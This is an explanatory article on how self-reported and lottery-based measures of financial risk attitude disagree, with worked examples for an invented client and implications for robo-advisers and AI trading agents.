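# Calibrating AI financial agents to clients whose risk measures disagree

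## What does an adviser need to know about a client's attitude to risk, and how is it measured?

In risk profiling, a financial adviser works out how much investment risk a client should carry. The result is usually expressed as a stock share, the percentage of the client's financial assets held in stocks and stock funds rather than in safer assets such as government bonds and cash. Stocks have a higher expected return than bonds or deposits, but they can lose a large part of their value within months. The right share therefore depends partly on the client's circumstances (income, debts, and when they need the money) and partly on how they feel about gains and losses. Advisers and researchers measure those feelings mainly by asking people to describe themselves (a self-report) or by watching them choose between gambles, usually for real money (a lottery measure). Software that advises clients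 or trades for them needs the same information.

Lena, an invented client, is 45 and has €100,000 to invest. She rates her willingness to take risks with money at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people rate themselves much lower. The mean answer in the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a large household survey, was 2.37 in 2014, according to SOEP's documentation page *Risk Aversion*, and Lena is more than one standard deviation above it. She then makes ten choices between lotteries and takes the safer one seven times. The average in the original experiment was a little over five, so her choices are more than one standard deviation more cautious than average. An adviser who relies on her rating will put a good deal more of her money in stocks than one who relies on her choices. Clients like Lena are not rare, because self-reports and lottery measures agree only weakly.

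### Willing and able

Both of Lena's scores concern her willingness to take risk, meaning how much risk she wants. An adviser also has to know her capacity for loss, meaning how much she can lose without harming her standard of living or her goals. *Assessing suitability* (2011), a UK Financial Services Authority consultation on guidance for advisers, covers both with the phrase the risk a customer is "willing and able to take".

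Suppose Lena needs the €100,000 in two years as the deposit on a flat. She may be relaxed about the stock market, but a 30% fall would still leave her unable to buy the flat, so she is willing to take the risk but not able to bear the loss. Other clients can bear more risk than they want to take. The investment platform Nucleus quotes an example from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the successor to the Financial Services Authority, about a Ms Singh who draws an income from her pension. She could manage on £200 less each month but did not want to lose more than £100, and her adviser went by the lower figure. That makes sense as a general rule, because being willing to take a risk does not help a client cover a loss, and being able to cover a loss is no reason to give a client more risk than they want.

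Advisers can accidentally conflate attitude to risk with capacity for loss. The Financial Services Authority criticised tools that combined these with age and the length of the investment in a single score, because arbitrary weights then allow one answer to cancel another. It cited as good practice a firm that used separate processes for attitude and capacity. The FCA's current page for advisers, *Assessing suitability*, still lists the two as separate things to find out. Both count towards suitability, the legal duty to recommend or trade only what fits the client.

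From here on, we assume Lena has a secure job, separate emergency savings and no need for the €100,000 for twenty years. She therefore has ample capacity for loss, but the adviser still needs to find out how much risk she wants.

### Asking the client

Lena's 5 is her answer to a SOEP question that asks, "How would you rate your willingness to take risks in the following areas?", where one of the areas is "in financial matters". (The German text has *Geldanlagen*, which is closer to "investments".) Respondents pick a number from 0, for risk averse, to 10, for fully prepared to take risks. Another question, which Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) call the general risk question in *Individual risk attitudes*, asks people whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them. An adviser needs to know which question the client answered in order to interpret the number. The mean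 answer to the general question in 2014 was 4.77, so a 5 on that question would have put Lena close to the average.

Anyone can answer such a question in a few seconds, without arithmetic, and can draw on everything they know about themselves. But the question doesn't specify stakes or probabilities. Dohmen and colleagues point out that someone's answer may reflect how dangerous they think the world is as well as how they feel about danger. The number also has no fixed meaning. The Financial Services Authority listed as poor practice a firm that just had customers pick a number from 1 to 10, because the customer and the firm might have quite different risks in mind for a 6. Economists add that respondents lose nothing by giving a careless or flattering answer.

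### Watching the client choose

Lottery measures pay participants based on their choices. The best-known is from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). In each of ten rows, the participant chooses between two lotteries. Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Both options in a row have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter then picks one row at random, plays the lottery the participant chose in it, and pays the prize. Because any row could be picked, participants do best by choosing the option they prefer in every row.

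| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A minus average payoff of B | Lena's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | A |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | A |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | A |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | A |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | A |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | A |
| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | A |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | B |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | B |
| 10 | 100% | −$1.85 | B |

In row 1, Option B offers a one in ten chance of $3.85 and otherwise pays ten cents. Option A is worth $1.17 more on average, and only someone who loves risk turns it down. A's average advantage shrinks to 83 cents in row 2, 50 cents in row 3 and 16 cents in row 4. In row 5, B pays 18 cents more on average, so a person who cares only about the average switches to B here, after four safe choices. Lena stays with A because B still has an even chance of leaving her with ten cents. She also chooses A in rows 6 and 7, giving up an average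 of 51 cents and 85 cents. In row 8, A pays $1.18 less on average and the chance of getting only ten cents from B has dropped to 20%, so she switches to B, and she chooses it again in row 9. Row 10 is a choice between a certain $2.00 from A and a certain $3.85 from B, and anyone who picks A there has probably misunderstood the task.

The switching point gives a range for how much average payoff a person will give up to avoid the bad prize. Lena gives up 85 cents in row 7 but refuses to give up $1.18 in row 8, so her limit is between those amounts. Some participants switch back and forth between the columns, and for them Holt and Laury count the A choices, whatever their order.

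Lena is above one average and below the other, but the two averages come from different groups. The SOEP samples adults living in Germany, whereas Holt and Laury recruited students and business school faculty at three American universities. A firm that wanted to use both measures would need averages from its own clients. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* also warns that people with less schooling may find the list hard, and a confused client can look cautious.

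### What risk aversion means

Economists interpret the switching point using expected-utility theory. In this theory, each amount of money x has a utility u(x), roughly how much the person values having it, and people choose the option with the highest average utility, not the highest average payoff. If each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

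The IZA overview compares two gambles. One pays $100 or nothing with equal chances, and the other pays $70 or $20 with equal chances, so their average payoffs are $50 and $45. For a person whose utility is the square root of the payoff, the first gamble has an average utility of 5, the same as a certain $25. The second has an average utility of about 6.4, the same as a certain $41. This person would therefore choose the second gamble, giving up $5 on average to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

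A common formula for utility is u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the logarithm of x when γ equals 1. The number γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or "risk aversion" for short. It is 0 for someone who looks only at averages, 0.5 for the square-root case, and higher for more cautious people. If a gamble had an even chance of raising or lowering a person's total wealth by 10%, someone with a risk aversion of 2 would pay 1% of their wealth to avoid it, and someone with a risk aversion of 5 would pay about 2.4%.

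On Holt and Laury's list, seven safe choices correspond to a coefficient between 0.68 and 0.97. For example, a person with a coefficient of 0.8 takes A in row 7, where the average utility is 5.67 for A and 5.53 for B. Like Lena, this person switches to B in row 8, where the average utility is 5.69 for A and 5.87 for B.

*Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) notes that economists usually use "risk preference" to mean an appetite for variable returns, whether the outcomes are gains or losses, while psychologists tend to mean a readiness to do rewarding things that could end in loss or harm. A 0 to 10 rating is closer to the psychologists' meaning, and a price list is closer to the economists'.

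### From risk aversion to a stock share

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, worked out how much an investor with constant relative risk aversion should hold in a risky asset when the alternative is a safe one. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) calls the result the Merton rule:

stock share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is how much more stocks are expected to earn than the safe rate. The variance is the square of stocks' volatility, which is the standard deviation of their yearly returns. If the volatility is 18%, the variance is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. With an excess return of 5%, a risk aversion of 2 gives 0.05 / (2 × 0.0324), or about 77% in stocks, and a risk aversion of 5 gives 0.05 / (5 × 0.0324), or about 31%.

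The rule balances expected return against risk. An investor who puts a share w of the portfolio into stocks expects to earn an extra w × 5% a year. The penalty for risk, in the same units, is half of risk aversion × w² × variance. The gain grows in proportion to w and the penalty in proportion to w², so adding stocks is worthwhile only up to a point. The rule gives the share at which the gain exceeds the penalty by the most. Because the rule divides by variance, doubling the volatility to 36% cuts the share from 77% to about 19%. Elm Wealth (2024) explains this by looking at the whole portfolio, where a quarter of the stocks at twice the volatility leaves the investor with half the overall risk.

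In Merton's model, the share doesn't depend on wealth or age. This follows from his assumptions, which include a constant expected return, price changes that are independent of one another, and no income except from investments. Real clients have salaries and pensions, and nobody knows the expected return. If it is 4% instead of 5%, the share at a risk aversion of 2 falls to 62%. The rule is most useful for showing how strongly the share depends on risk aversion.

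However, an adviser cannot simply put Lena's lottery result into the formula. A coefficient between 0.68 and 0.97 would put between 159% and 227% of her money in stocks, so she would have to borrow to invest even though she chose cautiously in the lotteries. The calculation behind the coefficient treats the prize as if it were all the money she had. If it also counted her €100,000, the same seven safe choices would imply a risk aversion above 50,000, and she would hold practically no stocks. Choices over a few dollars can rank Lena among other people, but neither they nor her 5 out of 10 can determine her stock share. The firm has to decide how to convert either result into a share.

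Suppose, for illustration, that a firm assigns a risk aversion of 2 to clients who are clearly more willing to take risk than average, and 5 to those who are clearly more cautious. Lena would have €77,000 in stocks if the firm used her self-report and €31,000 if it used her lottery choices. If stocks then fell by 40%, she would lose €30,800 in the first case and €12,400 in the second.

### How to judge a measure

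The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. If Lena worked through the price list again next month and made five safe choices, although nothing in her life or mind had changed, the difference from her first score would be error. Researchers often estimate reliability by the retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the first score does not help predict the second. Mata and colleagues explain that a whole population can grow more cautious with age and still have a high retest correlation, because the statistic measures people's positions relative to one another. Over several years, the correlation reflects real change as well as error, since some people's attitudes shift more than others'.

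A number can be reliable without measuring a client's attitude to risk. Lena's house number, for example, is reliable but has nothing to do with how she feels about risk. Convergent validity is how closely measures meant to capture the same thing agree. If a rating and a price list both capture willingness to take risk, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts what people do outside the test, such as whether they own stocks or sell them in a crash.

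### The systems that use the answer

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses fixed rules to turn a client's questionnaire answers into a portfolio, and usually manages the portfolio afterwards. The same answers always lead to the same share of stocks, and an auditor can read the rules. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, defines robo-advice more broadly in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, as advice or portfolio management through any automated or semi-automated client-facing system.

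A language-model adviser is a large language model, either a general chatbot or a specialised product, that gives investment advice in text. It may have no questionnaire to draw on, only what the client types. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) describes an American wealth platform that in November 2024 added an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. Users ask the assistant about single securities, retirement and taxes, as well as allocation and risk. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI.

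An autonomous trading agent places trades without asking the client to approve each one. The American broker Robinhood brought such agents to a mass market in September 2026. Its customers create their agents in the broker's app (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026, *Agentic Trading*) and can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). When a robo-adviser or a chatbot suggests a portfolio, Lena can decide that the stock share is too high before she invests. With a trading agent, she may not notice until the agent has already bought the stocks.

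## How weakly do self-reports and lottery choices agree, and which is more stable?

Lena's rating is bolder than average, but her lottery choices are more cautious than average. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to give the same people both kinds of measure, preferably several of each in case one questionnaire or task is unusual. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) is one of the most thorough attempts. In that study, 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk-taking.

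### Thirty-nine measures in a day

Twenty-two of the measures were self-reports, including SOEP's general and financial questions and scales for gambling, thrill-seeking and impulsiveness. Nine came from behavioural tasks, a group that includes lottery measures. Some of these tasks offered lotteries with stated odds, and one was a price list that the researchers scored by the switching point. Others were more like games, such as the balloon task, in which participants earn a little each time they pump up an on-screen balloon but lose those earnings if it bursts. The remaining eight were frequency measures, based on how often participants said they engaged in risky habits such as smoking, taking drugs or gambling. These also rely on people's word, but about specific acts rather than attitudes.

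Nearly all the tasks involved real money. Participants in Berlin received €80 for the day and a starting bonus of €10. At the end, the researchers drew one paid task at random, and its outcome could raise the bonus to at most €20 or reduce it to as little as zero.

Frey and colleagues then correlated every measure with every other, after removing the effects of age, sex and study centre. Without that adjustment, two measures could seem to agree just because men score higher on both. The average correlation was 0.06 between a self-report and a behavioural task, 0.08 between two tasks, and 0.20 between two self-reports. A person's result on one task therefore predicted their result on another only slightly better than it predicted their self-reports. The correlation between self-reports was not high either, but they covered matters as different as investing, driving and ethics.

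The researchers also checked whether the correlations had missed nonlinear agreement. On each measure, they ranked everyone from 1, for the most risk-taking person, to 1,507, and averaged each person's ranks. These averages spread out when measures agree, because the same people keep ranking near the top, and cluster near the middle when measures have nothing in common. The spread for the self-reports was between what perfect agreement and pure chance would produce, while the spread for the tasks was close to what random ranks would produce.

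### Other samples, and the pair an adviser would use

The 0.06 is an average over 198 pairs of measures, many of which no adviser would use to set a client's stock share, such as an impulsiveness scale and a balloon game. A question about risk and a price list might agree better. Lonnqvist, Verkasalo and colleagues (2015) tested a pair of that kind in *Measuring individual risk attitudes in the lab*. They compared Holt and Laury's price list with the questionnaire that Dohmen and colleagues recommend, which asks about several areas of life, and found that the two were "at best only weakly correlated".

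The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They used individual answers from 33 panels, which are repeated surveys of the same people over the years, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Where people had answered at least two measures in the same round, the researchers correlated them separately for men and women and for each age group.

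| Average correlation between | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports and other self-reports | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Behavioural tasks and other tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-reports and behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Self-reports and frequency measures | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Behavioural tasks and frequency measures | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Bagaïni and colleagues summarise the correlations across types of measure as around 0.1 or smaller. Their detailed results show a slightly higher but still weak correlation of 0.15 between self-reports and behavioural tasks, the pair that matters most to an adviser. Most of the behavioural measures in these surveys concerned investment, gambling or insurance, so balloon games do not explain the low correlation. Measures of the same type agreed better when they also concerned the same part of life, which is a reason to ask clients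 about money rather than about risk in general.

### What the self-reports have in common

Frey and colleagues also asked whether people have a general willingness to take risks that shows up across many measures. Psychologists asked the same question about intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical model can summarise what the tests share in a single number, called the general factor.

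Frey and colleagues split each score into a part that depends on a general factor, R, a part that depends on a narrower factor common to a few measures, and a remainder. One of the narrower factors covered financial risk-taking. R and seven narrower factors explained 31% of the differences between people's scores, and R accounted for about three fifths of that. Comparable models of intelligence tests explain around 50%.

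R explained a substantial part of the variance in many self-reports and frequency measures, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. The low correlations make this almost inevitable. If two measures have only R in common, their correlation is the product of their correlations with R. SOEP's general question correlates 0.57 with R, so a task that correlates 0.06 with that question would correlate about 0.1 with R (0.06 / 0.57). R would then explain about 1% of the task's variance (0.1 squared).

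The behavioural tasks did not form a general factor of their own, which suggests that R does not reflect the self-reports merely because there were more of them (22, against nine behavioural measures). The tasks produced at most a narrow factor for choices between lotteries, which was unrelated to R. When the researchers kept only the measures with strong links to a factor, 13 of the 39 remained, and none was a behavioural task.

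Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questions about themselves by recalling episodes from their lives. Different questions bring back many of the same episodes, so the answers resemble one another. A task gives people an unfamiliar problem, and they may work out what they want on the spot, influenced by how the task presents the risk. The bonus may also have been too small for people to take the tasks seriously, although the self-reports agreed with one another better even though no money was at stake.

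Self-reports may also agree with one another because people repeat the same mistaken picture of themselves. In response, Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on impulsiveness, a related trait. It found that self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by people who knew the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Friends and relatives can share a person's mistaken self-image, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

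### The label depends on the task

A firm that used a lottery measure would have to pick one, and the choice matters a great deal because a client who looks cautious on one task could easily look risk-seeking on another. A companion paper, *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017), examined six behavioural methods in 1,507 people. The results were inconsistent across methods whether they were compared on an absolute scale, by rank, or through the parameters of cumulative prospect theory, a model in which losses count for more than gains and people misweigh probabilities. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods, apparently this one, in which 88% of people switched at least once between risk-averse and risk-seeking.

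Pedroni and colleagues found that the tasks disagreed partly because people used different strategies in each one. They suggest that people may construct a preference when asked, in which case there is no fixed preference for the tasks to measure.

In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks with similar stakes. In one, students collected boxes worth 50 cents each from a set of 100, knowing that one box contained a bomb that would destroy all the earnings if collected. The other three were a price list like Holt and Laury's, a list of choices between a lottery and various sure amounts, and a single choice from a menu of lotteries. The same student's choices in two tasks were consistent in fewer than half of the comparisons, and the variation looked much like that in simulated random choices.

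However, the students also rated how risky their choices had been, and these ratings rose and fell with the risk they had actually taken. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that "inconsistent" may be the wrong word, since the students seemed to know that they were being bolder in one task than in another. This suggests that clients are not simply confused, but it does not help an adviser decide which task's result to apply to a client's savings.

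### Asking again months later

An adviser would have a reason to prefer the measure that gave more consistent results over time. Frey and colleagues retested 109 of the Berlin participants after six months. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-reports and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. The second figure is imprecise because the sample was so small, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.63.

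A measure can look stable just because nearly everyone gives the same answer. The researchers found, however, that people's scores varied about as much on self-reports as on tasks. R had a retest correlation of 0.85, higher than almost any single measure. Combining many measures can help because their random errors partly cancel out, but the factor that combined several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves.

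Lonnqvist and colleagues retested people after a year and found a wider gap in stability. Their questionnaire was highly stable, with a retest figure of 0.78 in an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes in the Lab* (2014). Holt and Laury's list showed virtually no stability. An adviser could therefore learn almost nothing from Lena's seven safe choices about how many she would make on the same list a year later.

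The same participants also played a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who may return some of it. The amounts they sent were quite stable over the year. People can therefore behave consistently with money in a laboratory, so the instability of the price list must have more to do with lotteries, or with how the list presents them.

Some researchers have found lottery measures to be much steadier. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) reports high reliability for two choice tasks and calls people's risk aversion "remarkably stable over time", though the study covered only several weeks. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, researchers estimated people's risk preferences by fitting a model to the risky choices they made on each of four visits. The average correlation between visits was 0.57 for 28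 people without depression and 0.54 for 47 patients. Both are not far below the 0.68 that Frey and colleagues found for self-reports.

The samples were small, but the results suggest that some lottery measures are better than others. A model fitted to many choices can filter out some of the noise that remains in a switching point. A robo-adviser that adds one ten-row list to its sign-up form would be using a method closer to the one in the study by Lonnqvist and colleagues.

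### Separating noise from change

For an adviser, a noisy measure and a change of attitude are different problems, since a client who has really become more cautious needs a new portfolio and a client whose answer wobbled does not. Bagaïni and colleagues separated the two with a model of how retest correlations fall as the gap between tests grows:

retest correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

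Here c is the share of the real differences between people that can change over time, and s is how stable that changeable part is from one year to the next. When there is no gap between tests, t is 0 and the retest correlation equals the reliability. Any shortfall from 1 is then noise, because nobody has had time to change.

Suppose a self-report has a reliability of 0.61, 40% of the real differences can change, and s is 0.8. Two tests taken in immediate succession would correlate at 0.61, and two tests taken five years apart at about 0.45. The drop from 0.61 to 0.45 would reflect real change, which would be a reason to ask the client again.

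The 0.61 in this example is the average reliability that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated for self-reports. Behavioural measures averaged 0.25, so about three quarters of the differences between people's scores were random error. Behavioural measures about investment averaged 0.33, still clearly lower than self-reports about investment. Across areas of life, average reliability for self-reports ranged from 0.52 for work to 0.66 for recreation, with investment in between.

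The 0.25 is well below the 0.46 that Frey and colleagues found for tasks over six months, even though an estimate without a time gap should be higher. Differences between the participants probably explain much of this. Frey and colleagues tested young adults in private cubicles with a laboratory manager on hand, whereas Bagaïni and colleagues used surveys of much more varied people. In the meta-analysis, the survey in which a measure appeared accounted for about 19% of the variation in retest correlations, more than any other factor. A client who fills in a lottery list at home on a phone is probably more like the survey respondents.

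Retest correlations for self-reports were highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old, a pattern that also appears in major personality traits. Lena's rating at 45 is therefore likely to hold up comparatively well, while a 22-year-old's is more likely to need updating after a few years. Bagaïni and colleagues found no noticeable effect of age on the stability of behavioural measures, which was low at all ages.

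### Asking more than one question

Bagaïni and colleagues also report that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one. This makes the gap between self-reports and tasks more striking, because most self-reports in their data were single questions, while most tasks combined several choices.

A standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives an idea of how much an adviser could gain. If one item has reliability r, the average of k similar items has a reliability of

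k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, four questions with a reliability of 0.61 each would have a combined reliability of 0.86. Five versions of a lottery measure with a reliability of 0.25 would reach about 0.63, roughly the reliability of a single question. The formula assumes that the items measure the same thing and that their errors are independent, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. The client's mood that day will affect the answers to all four questions if they appear on one screen. The assumptions look even more doubtful for lotteries, because Frey and colleagues gained little by combining several lottery tasks.

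Asking Lena three more questions about her attitude to investment losses would therefore be an easy way to make her self-report more dependable, but would not bring it much closer to her lottery choices. When Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error, the correlations rose but the gap between self-reports and tasks remained.

### Sorting clients into risk classes

Advisers usually sort clients into a few risk classes, each with its own portfolio, and rarely use a client's score directly. Suppose a firm divides 900 clients into three equal classes, once by self-report and once by lottery choices. If the correlation between the two measures is 0.1 and the scores follow a bell curve, the clients fall into the classes as follows.

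| | Cautious by lottery | Middle by lottery | Bold by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious by self-report** | 112 | 100 | 88 |
| **Middle by self-report** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Bold by self-report** | 88 | 100 | 112 |

If the measures were unrelated, every cell would contain 100 clients. With a correlation of 0.1, 324 clients (36%) fall in the same class on both measures, only 24 more than expected by chance. Another 176, about one in five, fall in the lowest class on one measure and the highest on the other.

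Under the same assumptions, among clients who rate their willingness to take risks more than one standard deviation above average, about one in eight make lottery choices that are more than one standard deviation more cautious than average. If the two measures were unrelated, the proportion would be about one in six, so Lena's bold self-rating makes her cautious lottery choices only slightly more surprising.

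We can translate the studies' correlations in the same way. The retest rows compare a client's class today with the class the same measure would give six months later.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same class | Opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated measures | 0 | 33% | 22% |
| Self-report and task (Frey and colleagues) | 0.06 | 35% | 21% |
| Self-report and task (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.15 | 37% | 18% |
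| Same task after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.46 | 48% | 10% |
| Same self-report after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 57% | 5% |

Self-reports are clearly a steadier basis for a risk class than lottery choices, but they are not steady enough to treat the class as a fixed trait. With a retest correlation of 0.68, 43% of clients would land in a different class after six months, mostly an adjacent one. If the firm held 77% stocks for its bold class and 31% for its cautious class, as in Lena's example, repeating the self-report would move about one client in twenty from one of these portfolios to the other, while replacing it with a lottery task would move about one in five.

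## Is the disagreement measurement error, or do the two measure different things?

If Lena's two scores differ only because each contains random error, her adviser can measure both more carefully and expect them to converge. If the rating and the price list measure different things, their scores will still disagree after careful measurement, and the adviser must decide which matters for her savings. Random error is certainly part of the explanation, since Bagaïni and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the variation in behavioural measures to it. It is hard to tell how much disagreement would remain without that error.

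### How noise hides agreement

Suppose a self-rating and a price list both measure people's true willingness to take risk, each with its own random error. Someone who happens to rate themselves too high is no more likely than anyone else to make too few safe choices. The errors therefore widen the spread of each measure's scores without making the two sets of scores vary together, which lowers their correlation. Even though both measure the same attitude, their expected correlation is only the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With Bagaïni and colleagues' average reliabilities of 0.61 for self-reports and 0.25 for behavioural measures, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.39.

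Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimate of the correlation without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Corrected for measurement error, an observed correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.1 / 0.39, or about 0.26, which is still weak. The correlation of 0.15 that Bagaïni and colleagues found between self-reports and behavioural tasks becomes 0.38. For noise alone to explain a correlation as low as 0.1, the lottery measure would need a reliability below 0.02.

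If a firm could measure both things perfectly and sorted its clients into three equal classes on each, 41% of clients would be in the same class on both measures at a correlation of 0.26, compared with 36% at a correlation of 0.1. At 0.26, 15% would still be in the highest class on one measure and the lowest on the other.

The corrected correlation is imprecise when reliability is low. Dividing by 0.39 multiplies both the observed correlation and its sampling error by about 2.6. In a sample of 200 people, an observed correlation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.24, and the correction widens this to −0.10 to 0.61. The reliabilities are uncertain too. If the lottery measure's reliability were 0.10, the corrected correlation would be 0.40, and if it were 0.50, the correlation would be 0.18.

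The last of these may be closer to the truth for laboratory tasks. *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks* (Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu, 2021) analysed 16 datasets in which people repeated one of four lottery tasks within a single session. Error made up about half of the variance in all four tasks.

The formula also corrects only for random error. If a client misreads the price list the same way every time, the formula treats the resulting score as a true attitude. It can't correct an individual result either, because it estimates how closely two measures would agree across a group. Lena's adviser can't use it to work out whether her seven safe choices were too many or too few.

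### Measuring everything twice

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a version of the correction that estimates the noise from participants' own answers. Each participant must complete every measure twice, for example two lottery lists and two self-ratings.

Suppose a researcher uses an ordinary regression to estimate how much people's self-ratings change with each additional safe choice. The estimated slope is the covariance of the two measures (how much they move together) divided by the variance of the safe choices. Random error in the safe choices doesn't change the covariance on average, but it increases the variance, so the estimated slope is too flat. With a reliability of 0.25, the slope would be a quarter of its true size.

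The second list, which statisticians call an instrument, provides a way round this. The researcher uses people's choices on the second list to predict their choices on the first, then relates the self-ratings to these predicted choices instead of the actual ones. A slip on one list doesn't help to predict a slip on the other, so the predictions reflect only what the two lists have in common. The formula for the slope now divides by the covariance between the two lists instead of the variance of one. If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1, the corrected slope is four times the ordinary one.

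Gillen and colleagues then swap the lists, using each once as the measure and once as the instrument, and combine the results. They use the duplicate self-ratings to convert the slope into a correlation free of noise in both the lists and the self-ratings. They call the method "obviously related instrumental variables", or ORIV, because the instrument is another measurement of the same thing.

When Gillen and colleagues applied a correction for measurement error to four ways of measuring risk attitudes in 819 Caltech students, the correlations between the methods rose substantially. They warn that researchers who ignore measurement error may "discover" phenomena that do not exist, and a supposed difference between two kinds of risk preference could be one of them. Caltech students are not typical investors, but measurement error is probably a bigger problem among the general public, since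 Snowberg and Yariv found more of it in non-student samples.

ORIV works only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. A participant who remembers the first answer and repeats it, or who is in an unusually bold mood for both, makes the same error twice, and the method treats that error as part of the person's risk attitude. The correction also needs a large sample. In simulations by Perez and colleagues, it almost eliminated the bias, but with 100 or 200 people a real relationship could still easily look like chance. A sample of 500 mostly solved that problem.

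*The convergent and external validity of risk preference elicitation* applied ORIV to a larger sample from the general population, 4,282 Dutch residents. The correction raised the correlations between methods, but clear differences between self-reports and lottery measures remained.

Researchers can also reduce noise directly by measuring people many times and averaging the results. In *External Validity of Risk Elicitation*, Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2025) followed 161 people from the general population for two weeks, who completed lottery tasks on odd days and questionnaires on even days. Averaging over more days made the scores far more reliable, but agreement between the measures rose only slightly. If noise were the main reason the measures disagree, agreement should have improved along with reliability.

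### A risk rating that also tracks generosity

Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, make the strongest case against using self-reports in place of lotteries. They combined eight datasets with 13,157 observations, including representative American samples, students, and older British people with little schooling. Participants rated their willingness to take risks, their altruism and four other traits from 0 to 10, and also made choices for money that were meant to measure the same traits.

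The key comparison comes from a representative sample of 1,950 Americans who completed both kinds of measure twice. In the risk task, people said which sure amount they considered as good as a given lottery. In the altruism task, they said how much of a sum of money they would give to another participant. After an ORIV correction, people's risk ratings had the following correlations with their choices.

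| Choices for money about | Corrected correlation with the risk rating |
|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.19 |
| Trust | 0.15 |
| Punishing unfair behaviour | 0.14 |
| Risk | 0.13 |
| Returning a favour | 0.07 |
| Impatience | 0.01 |

The correction made little difference here because the measures were not very noisy. Error accounted for 25% of the variance in the risk task and 18% in the self-rating, so a corrected correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a raw one of about 0.10. These shares are much lower than those in Bagaïni and colleagues' surveys, perhaps partly because participants here answered the questions again within the same survey and could remember their earlier answers.

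The self-rating was most closely related to choices in the altruism task, but chance could easily produce the gap of 0.06 between that task and the risk task, since the standard errors are 0.038 for altruism and 0.034 for risk. The safer conclusion is that the self-rating was no more closely related to choices about risk than to choices about sharing, trusting or punishing, which is still a problem for anyone who wants to use it to predict lottery choices.

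A second test also suggests that the two measure different things. Men rated their willingness to take risks about a third of a standard deviation higher than women of similar age, education and income. If the rating were just a noisy version of the lottery measure, controlling for lottery choices should eliminate this gap, but it stayed the same size. The measures also differed by region, with residents of the Upper Midwest looking very cautious by their self-ratings but fairly bold by their lottery choices.

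Chapman and colleagues also dispute that a 0 to 10 rating is easy to give. They compare it to rating one's own eyesight from 0 to 10 instead of taking an eye test. IZA World of Labor, by contrast, considers surveys simpler than paid games, particularly for people with less schooling. Chapman and colleagues found that people who did poorly on a short reasoning test were especially likely to answer 0, 5 or 10, as if rounding. Lena's 5 is one of those answers, so her adviser can't be sure whether she chose it carefully or settled for the middle. Switching to a lottery measure would not avoid the problem, because Chapman and colleagues found similar rounding in price lists.

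Their argument depends on treating choices for real money as the gold standard, as they openly state. On that view, whatever a self-report captures beyond those choices is a "confounding factor". The low correlations alone don't support this, because they would look the same if the self-report captured something real about risk that the lottery missed. The study's rating also concerned risk in general, whereas Lena answered a question about financial matters.

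### What people think of when they rate themselves

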